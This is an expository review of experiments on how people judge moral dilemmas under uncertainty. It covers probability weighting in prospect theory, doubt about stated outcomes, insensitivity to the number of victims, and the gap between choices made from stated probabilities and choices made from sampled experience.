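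A further problem is that a consequentialist of a less simple kind would give the same answers. Suppose someone kills only if the expected ratio is above *k*. This is the same as killing only if

expected lives saved − *k* × expected lives ended > 0.

A person who follows this rule may believe in a prohibition that enough good can override. Or they may add up good and bad, counting each killing as *k* times as bad as a death they fail to prevent. Ryazanov and colleagues discuss a rival theory of the second kind, in which people choose whatever has the most personal value for them. They prefer threshold deontology because they think it better explains why people treat doing harm and allowing it differently, but they say their studies cannot fully compare the theories or establish that a threshold causes people's judgments.

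In Study 4, support at an expected ratio of 5 fell from 93% when the threat was certain to 44% when it was improbable. This is harder to explain with a threshold, because someone whose threshold is an expected ratio of 2 should give the same answer in both cases. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, and that people have some freedom in how they fulfil the duty to save. They may therefore choose to save a few people for certain over giving many people a slightly better chance.

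This explains why people may prefer the sure benefit, but not why so many do. To explain that, Ryazanov and colleagues have to add that people place a high value on saving someone for certain, which nearly restates the result. A utility function could produce the same pattern without the duties if it were linear in the number of people killed but rose ever more slowly with the number saved, like the cautious rescuer's square root function. The thresholds describe how people trade off killing against saving when both are certain, and their attitude to uncertain benefits has to be described separately.

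### When people do not believe that an outcome is certain

All these comparisons assume that people who read a certain-outcome dilemma accept that its outcomes are certain. Often they don't.

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked people to estimate for themselves how likely the outcomes were. In one dilemma, the reader is driving a truck towards a car with five people in it and can swerve into a bystander. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the reader pushes an innocent person off a cliff. In their first study, 82% thought that killing the one person was morally better in the car dilemma, against 47% in the hostage dilemma. But participants thought that the five were less likely to be saved by killing the one in the hostage dilemma, perhaps because they did not trust the gangster to keep his word.

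The scenarios in that study stated only who would die, so Shou and Song ran a second study with 401 people that also stated who would survive. The added information made little difference. On average, participants put the chance of the stated deaths at about 77% and the chance of the stated survivals at only about 54%.

In the 2020 follow-up, 84 people judged 18 dilemmas from the research literature. Asked what would happen if someone killed the one, they rated the five's survival as 100% likely in only 14% of answers, and the one's death as 100% likely in only 38%. People were more likely to favour killing the one if they gave the five a better chance of surviving if the one was killed, or a worse chance otherwise.

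Shou and Song tested whether people choose first and then adjust their estimates to justify the choice. They asked some participants for the estimates before the choice, and offered others a third option in which nobody dies. Nearly everyone offered the third option took it, and so had no reason to justify killing or not killing. The estimates were about the same in every group. Shou and colleagues repeated the check with an attractive and an unattractive third option, and again found no significant difference. These results make after-the-fact justification less likely, but they do not prove that the estimates cause the choices.

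A better test is to change what people believe. In their second study, Shou and colleagues gave eight dilemmas to 272 people. Half read that the outcomes "will" happen, and half that they had a "100% chance" of happening. The percentages increased support for killing by between 4 and 14 percentage points in the seven dilemmas for which they list figures. Support rose from 78% to 82% in the trolley case and from 71% to 81% in a dilemma about people in an overloaded lifeboat. Shou and colleagues conclude that people do not read "will" as meaning 100%. They also consider that numbers may simply put people in a more calculating frame of mind, which their design cannot rule out.

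Alzahrani (2016), in *Uncertainty and utilitarian moral decision-making*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In nine experiments, she found that people chose to save the larger number more often when the dilemma described the consequences fully, with pictures as well as text. Her explanation is that the usual short descriptions leave readers uncertain about what will happen.

How much of people's reluctance to kill can disbelief explain? Take the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Only 24% of the follow-up's participants favoured pushing him, while 55% favoured diverting the trolley in the original version. The text of both dilemmas implies that acting leaves five people alive and inaction leaves one, a gain of four. The participants' average estimates imply a smaller gain. For the footbridge, assuming that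 the five live or die together, the expected numbers of survivors are

- if someone pushes the man: 5 × 0.685 + 0.136 ≈ 3.6
- if nobody does: 5 × 0.255 + 0.868 ≈ 2.1

The expected gain is thus about 1.4 lives, compared with about 2.5 in the original trolley problem, so disbelief may explain part of the difference between the two dilemmas. But based on these averages, pushing the man still saves more people, and three quarters of participants opposed it. Shou and colleagues also calculated expected values for each participant and found that many did not choose the option that would save more people by their own estimates.

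This is a problem for transfer because an answer to a certain-outcome dilemma may already combine what a person values with how likely that person thinks the outcomes are. Anyone who treats the answer as a pure statement of value and multiplies by the real probabilities will count uncertainty twice. The Moral Machine's decisions come without respondents' estimates of how likely the outcomes were, so nobody can correct them for this. A respondent who spared the pedestrians may have cared more about pedestrians, or may have doubted that the car's passengers would really die.

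### Why uncertainty lowers approval

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, lists three explanations for why people are less willing to sacrifice someone when outcomes are uncertain. People may discount uncertain benefits, fall back on moral rules when they cannot tell what will happen, or be especially concerned about losses.

The review uses a method that can help tell these apart. Researchers write each dilemma in four versions. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director can stop a virus with a drug that will kill an infected student, and the virus either is deadly to children and the elderly or causes only stomach cramps. In the other two, the director can save the student by sending her home for treatment, at the risk of spreading the virus. Researchers estimate from the pattern of answers how much people respond to consequences,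 how much they respond to moral norms, and how much they prefer doing nothing regardless of either. Gawronski and Ng report that uncertainty makes people less sensitive to consequences, and find no clear evidence that it affects their response to norms or their preference for doing nothing.

This result supports discounting over a retreat to rules, which should have made people more sensitive to norms. Fleischhut and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. If uncertainty drove people towards rules, fewer of them should have cited a trade-off between benefits and harms in foresight than in hindsight. The share who cited one was 39% in foresight, 46% in hindsight when the harm had occurred and 38% in hindsight when it had not, and the reasons people gave did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither result rules out a small shift towards rules.

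If people do discount uncertain benefits, they must discount them by more than the probabilities warrant. The expected benefit was constant in Study 4, so multiplying each benefit by its probability would have left support unchanged. Explaining why people would discount benefits this steeply, but not harms, requires an account of how they weigh probabilities.

If concern about losses means avoiding the worst case, it does not explain much, because people in Song and colleagues' dilemmas still tended to prefer acting when its worst case was six deaths, against five from doing nothing. It could also mean a dislike of sure losses. Shou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the one person was certain to die if the participant chose to kill. Most of those who had chosen to kill changed their minds as soon as the five were less than certain to die otherwise. They seem to have preferred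 a gamble with a higher expected number of deaths to one sure death. That preference would explain Study 4, where killing is the sure loss and waiting is the gamble. But in Study 3 waiting is the sure loss, so people should have been keener to fire the rocket when its harm was uncertain, and they were not.

A narrower explanation fits both studies: people hate to kill someone for nothing. In Study 3, the rocket always saved the people in the house, so no death in the field was in vain. In Study 4, support fell as the chance that the deaths were pointless rose from zero to 99%. An experimenter could test this explanation by holding the expected ratio fixed and comparing a rescue that may fail with one that may turn out to have been unnecessary.

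## How people weigh probabilities when lives are at stake

In the missile dilemma, people became much less willing to kill as the benefit became less likely, even though the expected benefit stayed the same. Perhaps people do not take stated probabilities at face value. Psychologists and economists have studied this possibility for decades, mostly with gambles for money, and their leading theory makes specific predictions about gambles with lives.

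### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles, whether or not they choose well. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, extended it to gambles with any number of outcomes. It has three main parts:

- A reference point. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, often the present state of affairs.
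- A value function, which assigns a value to each gain or loss. It flattens out in both directions, so that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). It is also steeper for losses than for gains (loss aversion).
- A weighting function, which replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*).

Loss aversion has become controversial. In *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) report that evidence has accumulated against treating it as a fundamental regularity.

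A common formula for the weights is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. With γ = 0.61, a typical estimate for monetary gains, a 1% chance has a weight of about 0.06, a 10% chance 0.19, a 50% chance 0.42, and a 90% chance 0.71. The weights measure how much a probability counts in a choice, not how likely someone believes the outcome is, so a person can know that the chance of winning is 10% and still give it a weight of 0.19.

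The curve is steepest at its ends. Going from certainty to 99% lowers the weight by about 0.09, ten times as much as going from 11% to 10%. This is how the theory explains the choices in Allais's lottery, where one losing ticket in 100 turned a sure gain into a risky one. The formula is unreliable very close to 0 and 100%. Tversky and Kahneman note that people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it.

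Together, the value and weighting functions imply what Tversky and Kahneman call a fourfold pattern. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and they seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Yeo cites an experiment in which people would pay $63 on average for a 90% chance of $100, less than its expected value of $90. For a 5% chance of $100 they would pay $10, twice its expected value.

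Certain-outcome dilemmas contain no information about γ, since *w*(0) = 0 and *w*(1) = 1 whatever its value.

The weighting function does not explain the missile result, however. It gives a 1% chance more than five times its proper weight. If value is proportional to lives, a 1% chance of saving 100 times as many people should therefore have been more attractive than the sure rescue, but people liked it far less.

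### The rescue at 90% and at 10%

Assuming again that value is proportional to lives, the theory also predicts the captain's choice in the storm. A 90% chance of saving 50 people counts as 0.71 × 50 ≈ 36 lives, fewer than the 45 saved by the sure rescue, so the theory predicts that the captain will choose the sure rescue. If the gamble has only a 10% chance of saving all 50 and the sure rescue saves five, the expected values still match, but the gamble counts as 0.19 × 50 ≈ 9 lives, so the theory predicts that the captain will gamble.

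The same reversal occurs if the captain changes the reference point and thinks of deaths as losses, using the same weights. In the 90% version, the gamble is a 10% chance of losing 50 people, which counts as about nine deaths, against five for the sure plan. In the 10% version, the gamble counts as about 36 deaths, against 45 for the sure plan. The captain therefore prefers the same plan in each version as before.

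Yeo tested this pair of cases with 400 people recruited online. Half read about the rescue, and the other half read about a factory floor with 50 people, where a bystander can either disperse toxic gas among everyone or concentrate it on a few. Within each half, some saw the 90% version and some the 10% version. They could answer that they were morally required to choose the gamble (which Yeo counts as moral risk seeking), morally required to choose the sure option (risk aversion), or permitted to choose either (risk neutrality).

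Earlier experiments had not separated these views. Someone who is very confident that a person "should" take a gamble may think it obligatory or merely acceptable. A rating in the middle of the scale is just as unclear, because it could come from someone who is torn or from someone who is sure that both options are fine.

About half of the participants failed an attention check, which left 201 usable answers, 98 about the rescue and 103 about the gas. Yeo found no sign of a reversal, as the pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the 90% and 10% versions of either case. Risk seeking and risk neutrality were common, and risk aversion was the least popular view in both cases, although the data were compatible with an even three-way split.

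The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a shift of 20 percentage points in how many people chose an answer. Yeo calls the evidence provisional. A further study asked about a single person's remaining years of life. In one case, a bystander could give a poisoned stranger either an antidote with a 90% chance of ten more years or one that guaranteed nine. This study had 189 usable answers and again found no significant effect of probability. Four comparisons without a detectable reversal are somewhat better evidence than one, but all four had samples small enough to miss a substantial shift.

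People may be distorting probabilities even if there really is no reversal. Suppose a captain overweights small chances but also values each additional life less than the one before. At 10%, these two tendencies have opposite effects on the captain's choice, so they could offset each other.

| How the captain evaluates the plans | 45 for sure or a 90% chance of 50 | 5 for sure or a 10% chance of 50 |
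|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to lives, weighted probabilities | 45 against 35.6: sure rescue | 5 against 9.3: gamble |
| Square root of lives, true probabilities | 6.71 against 6.36: sure rescue | 2.24 against 0.71: sure rescue |
| Square root of lives, weighted probabilities | 6.71 against 5.03: sure rescue | 2.24 against 1.32: sure rescue |

The captain in the bottom row distorts probabilities by the same amount as the one in the top row, but never switches plans. This cannot be the main explanation of Yeo's results, because people like the bottom-row captain would mostly have insisted on the sure rescue, which was the least popular answer.

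Standard prospect theory is worse at explaining the view that the captain must gamble at 90%. Kamm's appeal to solidarity fits that view better. As Yeo points out, solidarity may require giving everyone a chance only if that chance is significant. Someone who thinks 90% is significant and 10% is not would then switch in the opposite direction from people who gamble with money. Each of Yeo's participants saw only one version, so switches in the two directions could have cancelled out in the totals.

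### Gambling with years of life

The form of the question may also matter. Oliver (2018), in *Your money and your life*, asked 60 postgraduates and university staff to imagine an illness that would kill them within days. One treatment offered a 90% chance of 36 more months of life and otherwise did nothing. In one set of questions, participants named the smallest guaranteed number of months they would accept instead. In another set, several weeks earlier or later, they chose between the gamble and its expected value, here 32.4 months.

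The reversal was large when participants named a number. Excluding those who were risk neutral, 81% were risk averse at a 90% chance of gaining 36 months, but only 15% were at a 10% chance. When participants chose directly, the figures were 68% and 46%. For a gain of 180 months, direct choices showed no reversal, with 72% choosing the sure option at a 90% chance and 74% at a 10% chance.

Oliver suggests that people asked to name a number of months start from the largest number in the question and do not adjust it enough for its low probability. If so, some of the apparent overweighting of small chances comes from how researchers ask the question. Yeo's participants compared a gamble directly with its expected value, so Oliver's results would lead us to expect a weak reversal at most, even if moral choices are not special.

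Researchers can also separate probability weights from values by using years of life as the outcome. In *Prospect theory in the health domain*, Attema, Brouwer and L’Haridon (2013) told students to imagine that they had 30 healthy years left. The students then considered drugs that would add or remove either a fixed number of years or one of two numbers of years with equal probability. From 73 students’ answers, they estimated that an even chance had a weight of 0.46 for gains and 0.49 for losses. Only the weight for gains differed significantly from 0.5.

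The students valued gains almost in proportion to the number of years gained, which alone would have made them nearly indifferent between the gambles and the sure gains. Yet 55% of their answers were risk averse. The low weight they gave to an even chance explained most of this caution. When Attema and colleagues reanalysed the answers assuming that people use the true probabilities, the same caution appeared as a curved utility function.

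The results for losses do not fit the fourfold pattern. About 52% of the answers about losses were risk averse too, and hardly any were risk seeking. The students were less loss averse than people usually are about money. Attema and colleagues used only a probability of one half, so their data cannot show whether people overweight small chances of living longer.

These were choices about one's own life, unlike the captain's choice. When people choose between public policies that affect others, they give a stated chance of losing lives less weight than the same chance of losing public money. This makes them more willing to gamble when every option involves losing lives. But they are also more loss averse about lives, so they are less willing to accept a gamble that could either save lives or lose them. Weights estimated from choices about money would therefore be a poor substitute for weights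 estimated from choices about lives.

### Where a risk starts and where it ends

If the weighting curve is steepest near 0 and 100%, it matters where an increase in risk begins. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,019 people in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*. In half of their scenarios, Harry can save two people for certain, but only by raising the risk of death for four bystanders by 25 percentage points. The plan adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 expected death wherever the increase begins. Participants rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that Harry should go ahead.

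| Bystanders' risk of death | Added weight if γ = 0.61 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 0.29 | 1.55 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 75% to 100% | 0.43 | −0.55 |

Prospect theory correctly predicts that people will object most to the increase that makes death certain. But it also predicts that raising the risk from 0 to 25% will seem worse than either of the middle increases, whereas people found it the most acceptable. Support for an increase fell steadily as the starting risk rose, and the trend remained when Ryazanov and colleagues excluded the increase to 100%.

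In the other scenarios, Harry kills one bystander to lower the risk to eight people by 25 percentage points. Mean ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 and did not differ significantly with the starting level of risk.

A further study of 329 people found that they judged the harm mainly by the final level of risk. Plans that left the bystanders with a 50% risk had an average rating of 1.27, compared with −1.18 for plans that left them with a 100% risk. Ratings did not differ significantly between plans that raised the risk by 25 percentage points and plans that raised it by 50, even among people who correctly recalled both the initial and the final risk.

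This focus on the final risk can lead to strange choices. Suppose Harry must raise the risk of death either from 0 to 85% for one group of four people or from 85% to 100% for another group of four. The first option adds 3.4 expected deaths, and the second adds 0.6. When people saw both options side by side, they preferred the first on average, perhaps because they thought the second group should keep its last chance of survival. When 95% replaced 85%, they had no significant preference, though the options then added 3.8 and 0.2 expected deaths.

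When people rated the plans one at a time, they favoured raising a risk from 95% to 100% and opposed raising one from 0% to 95%. Comparing the plans directly thus moved their judgments further from expected value. Ryazanov and colleagues regard the side-by-side answers as people's considered judgments, but doubt that those answers are easier to defend than the separate ratings.

The pattern did not appear with money in a study of 809 people. Support for a plan to rescue a $5,000 investment was about the same whether the plan raised the chance of losing a $10,000 investment from 5% to 50% or from 50% to 95%. When the equivalent plan saved five people and endangered ten, the mean rating fell from 0.71 for the first increase to −0.56 for the second. This is good evidence that people treat risks to bystanders differently from risks to investments. It does not show that they take probabilities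 of losing money at face value, because a probability-weighting function with γ = 0.61 would give the two increases fairly similar weights (0.29 and 0.37).

This result and the same team's 2023 finding that the probability of harm made no significant difference in the missile dilemma would both fit if people objected in proportion to the expected deaths among bystanders after the act, including those they already faced. In the missile dilemma, the people in the field were safe to begin with, and their number fell as their risk rose, so the expected number of deaths never changed. Harry always endangers four people, so the expected deaths rise from one at a final risk of 25% to four at 100%. The rule is only approximate, since it cannot explain why people who rated one plan at a time were so much more opposed to raising a risk from 0 to 95% than from 95% to 100%.

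In a typical dilemma with certain outcomes, the action raises the victim's risk from 0 to 100%. The increase in risk and the final risk are therefore equal, so researchers can't tell which one a respondent cares about. The two differ whenever the people an action endangers were already in some danger.

### Insensitivity to numbers of victims

The captains who used square roots were cautious partly or entirely because they valued each additional life less than the one before. Slovic (2024) argues in *Valuing life* that people's feelings work this way. Saving one person feels very important if nobody else is in danger, but we hardly feel the difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. Slovic calls this psychic numbing and thinks it is a serious moral error. He argues that, on reflection, every life should count equally, except that lives may count for more when a whole people or species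 is close to extinction.

In one experiment, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Those answers imply a value of $1,111 per life in the smaller group and $100 in the larger. However, people may have been thinking about the proportion of lives saved rather than the number. The median answers were 60% of the smaller group and 34% of the larger. The same researchers found that people were less willing to send aid that would save 4,500 refugees when the camp was larger. This suggests that proportions matter, which a value function for the number of lives saved alone cannot capture.

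People are sometimes less concerned when more lives are at stake. When researchers in Israel asked for $300,000 to treat either one sick child or a group of eight, donors gave more for the single child. Few people would say it is better to save one child than eight, and the Moral Machine's respondents strongly preferred saving more lives. But each donor saw only one appeal and couldn't compare the two.

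None of these studies involved a gamble. Questions about certain outcomes can therefore reveal diminishing sensitivity to the number of victims if they ask how much people would give or give up, but they cannot reveal how people weight probabilities.

The best-known experiment on gambles with lives is the Asian disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. An outbreak will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One program will save 200 people, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the sure program. But when the outcomes are described as deaths, with 400 people dying under the sure program and a two-thirds chance that 600 will die under the other, most people choose the gamble.

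In the first version, the formula gives a one-third chance a weight of 0.34, which is too small a change to explain people's caution. Diminishing sensitivity can explain it if saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600. In the second version, both parts of the theory favour the gamble. The formula gives a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths a weight of only 0.51, and 400 deaths may feel more than two thirds as bad as 600.

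Yeo credits a simpler explanation to the psychologist David Mandel. The sentence "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so readers may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. Likewise, they may take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On these readings, the two sure programs, which are meant to be identical, differ, and it makes sense to prefer the first. When Mandel specified what would happen to everyone, or said that "exactly" a certain number would be saved, the effect of the wording disappeared.

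Yeo's descriptions therefore always gave both the number of survivors and the number of deaths. People may still doubt a sure option, since participants in Shou and Song's study doubted that the five would survive even when told they would.

### Rare catastrophes

Catastrophic risks combine small probabilities with large numbers of victims, so the two distortions work against each other. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected loss as 100 certain deaths. With γ = 0.61, people would weight the 1% chance as about 5.5%. If they valued lives in proportion to their number, they would treat the gamble like about 550 certain deaths and worry about it far too much. But if the badness of deaths grows only with the square root of their number, the gamble scores 0.055 × √10,000 = 5.5 and the 100 certain deaths score √100 = 10, so people would worry too little about the gamble despite overweighting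 its probability.

Slovic believes that numbing has shaped nuclear planning. When the United States replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs, the expected death toll of its war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with the planners, nobody had judged the increase necessary. The new bombs would kill more people when aimed at the same targets. This is an example of indifference to numbers, but we cannot infer the shape of anyone's value function from it, and the planners also had military and bureaucratic reasons for their decisions.

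Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, measured how 91 people, mostly students in Rome, weigh a small chance of a large loss. The losses were imaginary sums of up to €10,000. Participants gave a 5% chance an average weight of 0.16, but individual weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.60, so some people nearly ignored the risk while others treated it as more likely than not. For each gamble, participants named a sure loss that was just as bad. Oliver's results suggest that this method exaggerates the weight of small chances.

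Manghi and Di Cagno then gave each participant €20 and asked how much they would pay to remove a 5% chance of losing it all. Participants offered an average of €2.21, about twice the expected loss, when the computer made a separate draw for each person, and €1.92 when a single draw decided for everyone in the room. Manghi and Di Cagno call this difference the shared burden effect and suggest that it helps explain why societies spend too little on preparing for disasters. In a survey afterwards, participants also said they would pay less to insure against nuclear war than against a fatal illness, though those two dangers differ in many other ways.

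The difference in the experiment was only 29 cents, and it involved money, not lives. It may also have reflected a dislike of losing when others do not, more than how bad the loss seemed. Still, people responded to whether they would lose together or separately, even though each person's own risk was the same in both conditions. A survey with certain outcomes could not have detected this, because when everyone is sure to lose, one draw and many draws have the same result.

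## Stated probabilities and experienced ones

In most of the experiments so far, people read the probabilities on a page, but outside the laboratory they seldom get such figures. A nurse learns how often a drug causes side effects by giving it to patients, and a driver learns how often pedestrians step into the road by driving. Psychologists have found that people who learn the odds from experience often choose differently from people who read them, even when the true odds are the same. They call this difference the description-experience gap.

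### The sampling task

Experimenters usually study the gap with two buttons on a computer screen. Each button stands for a gamble that participants initially know nothing about. Pressing a button shows one outcome, drawn at random using the gamble's true probabilities. Participants can press both buttons as often as they like, at no cost. When they have seen enough, they choose one button for a final draw that counts. Other participants read the outcomes and probabilities instead of sampling.

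*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) illustrates the usual finding with results from a 2004 experiment that helped start this line of research.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
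| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% |

In the top row, the rare outcome is a large loss. Most people who read about the gamble avoided it, while most who sampled its outcomes took it. In the bottom row, the rare outcome is winning nothing, which has a 20% chance and again put off readers much more than samplers. The usual summary is that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they sample them.

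Wulff and colleagues analyzed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points when they counted choices that fit a low weight on the rare event, and 13.4 points when they counted choices that prospect theory predicts with its typical weights. The gap varied a lot, and on the first measure only 21 of 33 data sets showed one in the expected direction.

The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and 7.5 points when both were risky. One likely reason is that the effects of rare events can cancel out when both options have them. Many moral dilemmas about risk have one safe option, including the captain's choice between a sure rescue and a gamble. If the pattern for money holds for moral choices, the format matters most in dilemmas like these.

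### A rare harm in a small sample

Suppose a drug seriously harms 5% of the patients who take it, and 100 doctors each give it to 20 patients. The chance that a particular doctor sees no harm at all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

About 36 of the doctors will see no harmed patients. About 38 will see exactly one, which matches the true rate, and the remaining 26 will see two or more and may think the drug at least twice as dangerous as it is. The average over all 100 doctors is correct, but more of them see too little harm than too much. Researchers call this sampling bias. It gets worse as the harm gets rarer. If the drug harms 1% of patients, about 82 of the doctors will see no harm, and a doctor would have to treat 299 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

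Small samples are normal in the experiments too. Wulff and colleagues found that people typically drew 20 times from the two buttons together, and only 14 times when one option was safe. In 36% of trials, they stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. (That this matches the share of doctors with spotless records is a coincidence.)

Real harms are often much rarer. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff discuss the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which causes seizures with fever in 2 to 16 of every 10,000 people. At the lower rate, a physician would have to give 23,024 injections to be 99% sure of seeing at least one case. A physician who goes by experience will probably give the seizures too little weight, while a parent who reads about them may give them too much.

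Reading about risks can push people in different directions, depending on which rare events the writer chose to mention. If the parent's leaflet also lists the small risk that an unvaccinated child who is exposed to measles will die of it, the parent may overweight both risks.

Experience can also lead people to give a rare harm too much weight. If the first patient to take the drug is badly hurt, the doctor may stop prescribing it and never see the 19 good results that would have shown the injury was rare. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. The effect can fade when people cannot avoid the activity. Hertwig and Wulff cite a finding that drivers are much less likely to speed in the two months after a severe collision, and suggest that drivers return to their old habits as they make more safe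 journeys.

### Why the gap occurs

A doctor who has seen no harm in 20 patients and ignores the risk is underweighting the true 5%, but is responding accurately to those 20 cases. If all samplers are like this doctor, the gap is due to their information rather than their attitude to risk, and people with accurate samples would choose as readers do.

Wulff and colleagues tested this by selecting trials in which the sample happened to be nearly accurate, such as those where a 10% event had come up between 9% and 11% of the time. Six of the choice problems had enough of these trials to analyse, and the gap remained in five. Sampling bias was the largest cause they found, but apparently not the only one. Samplers may also forget some of what they saw, dislike not knowing whether their sample is typical, or react differently to a series of outcomes than to a percentage.

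Kopsacheilis (2018), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Individual and Social Decisions Under Risk and Uncertainty*, reports an experiment that tested these explanations one at a time. The 198 participants chose between sure sums of money and gambles on the colour of a card drawn from a deck. Different groups learned about the deck in different ways:

- One group read the percentage of each colour.
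- One turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and kept a record of the cards on screen.
- One did the same without the record, which tests memory.
- One had the record but did not know that the 40 cards were the whole deck, which tests ambiguity.
- One had the record but saw only 18 cards, so the sample could not match the deck exactly.

Overall, samplers made choices that fit overweighting of rare events about nine percentage points less often than readers did, a gap close to the average in the meta-analysis. Only sampling bias had a statistically significant effect on its own, when the 18 cards contained too few of the rare colour. Memory, ambiguity and information format each shifted choices in the expected direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects, and Kopsacheilis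 still considers these factors important.

The decision weights that Kopsacheilis estimated are more surprising, because people whose sample matched the deck still overweighted rare events. When the rare colour came up too seldom, the weights were close to the true probabilities, because people gave too much weight to the rare events they saw, which offset seeing too few. These two errors will not cancel out in general, since the size of one depends on how many cards a person happens to see. In another of the thesis's experiments, people who sampled a lot also overweighted rare events, though less than people who read the probabilities did.

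This contradicts the usual summary, in which samplers underweight rare events. Earlier research is mixed. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting in decisions from experience and 14 found overweighting. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement.

### Are choices from samples less biased?

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that even an accurate sample contains less information than a stated probability. Suppose a manager can keep an old product that reliably earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. The new product is better on average if its chance of success is above one in six. A manager who is told that the chance is 20% knows that launching is better on average. A manager who has seen one success in five similar launches has observed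 the same rate, but the true chance could still be below one in six. The probability of that is 26% if every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The second manager can therefore defend keeping the old product more easily, even though a researcher would count that choice as underweighting the 20% chance in both cases.

Klingebiel and Zhu added a group that read a record of somebody else's draws, to separate the effect of having only a sample from the effect of drawing it. Across two experiments with 513 people, about a third of the gap came from having a sample instead of a known probability, and the rest came from drawing the sample in person.

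Klingebiel and Zhu also estimated γ, which is 1 for people who take probabilities at face value and lower for those who overweight small ones. The estimates were 0.78 for people who read probabilities, 0.94 for people who read a record and 1.22 for people who drew their own samples. Choices based on samples also tracked the strength of the evidence better and more often maximised the expected payoff. They conclude that people who decide from samples may come closer to unbiased weighting than people who know the exact probabilities.

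Their own estimates support this better for reading a record than for sampling in person, since the sampling estimate of 1.22 is about as far above 1 as 0.78 is below it. The error ranges are wide, and all three include 1. Their reanalysis of older experiments is more favourable to sampling, with estimates of 0.74 for readers and 1.04 for samplers.

A bigger problem is that a rare harm may never appear in a doctor's sample. Klingebiel and Zhu excluded samples without the rare outcome from their main analyses because people cannot weight an event they have not seen. That is reasonable for estimating γ. But if the drug harmed 1% of patients, 82 of the 100 doctors would have such samples, and the other 18 doctors' ability to weigh probabilities well would do little to protect the patients of those 82.

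### Sampling when other people are affected

In all of these experiments, participants made choices about their own money. Kopsacheilis and two colleagues also looked for a gap in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Some participants read how likely their partner was to cooperate, while others learned it by sampling.

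Participants cooperated more when their partner was more likely to cooperate, whether they were told the odds or learned them by sampling. Rare cooperation and rare defection seemed to count for more among those who sampled, which is the reverse of the usual gap, and sampling bias did not explain the difference. Kopsacheilis attributes this to people responding less to social information that they gather by sampling, because they already have firm expectations about how others behave. A few observations therefore change their minds less than they would with an unfamiliar gamble, where they have no particular expectations. The experiment later appeared in *Conditional cooperation under uncertainty* (Kopsacheilis, van Dolder and Isler, 2025).

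If this explanation is right, researchers cannot use the gap found in monetary gambles to correct moral choices. People also have firm expectations about doctors, drivers and strangers, so the gap in a moral choice might be in either direction. The game is only a rough guide to moral choices, because the players' own earnings were also at stake.

Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig (2019), in *Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience*, compared choices people made for themselves with choices that affected only someone else. Participants sampled from decks of cards that paid different sums, then chose one deck for themselves and one for a stranger in the room. In some choices, one deck had steady payoffs and the other had a higher average but more variable payoffs. Participants picked the steadier deck for the stranger more often than for themselves,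 by 35 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. When the two decks had the same average payoff, participants chose no differently for the stranger than for themselves.

Olschewski and colleagues found that most of the caution people seemed to show with a stranger's money was spite. Choices between steady and variable decks could not separate spite from risk aversion, so the experiments also offered choices in which one deck had a higher average and was no more variable than the other. Caution gave no reason to pick the worse deck in these choices, yet 26 of the 58 participants in the first experiment nearly always picked it for the stranger, and 13 of 67 in the second usually did. These people accounted for most of the apparent caution. Participants who gave the stranger the better deck chose much the same way for the stranger as for themselves.

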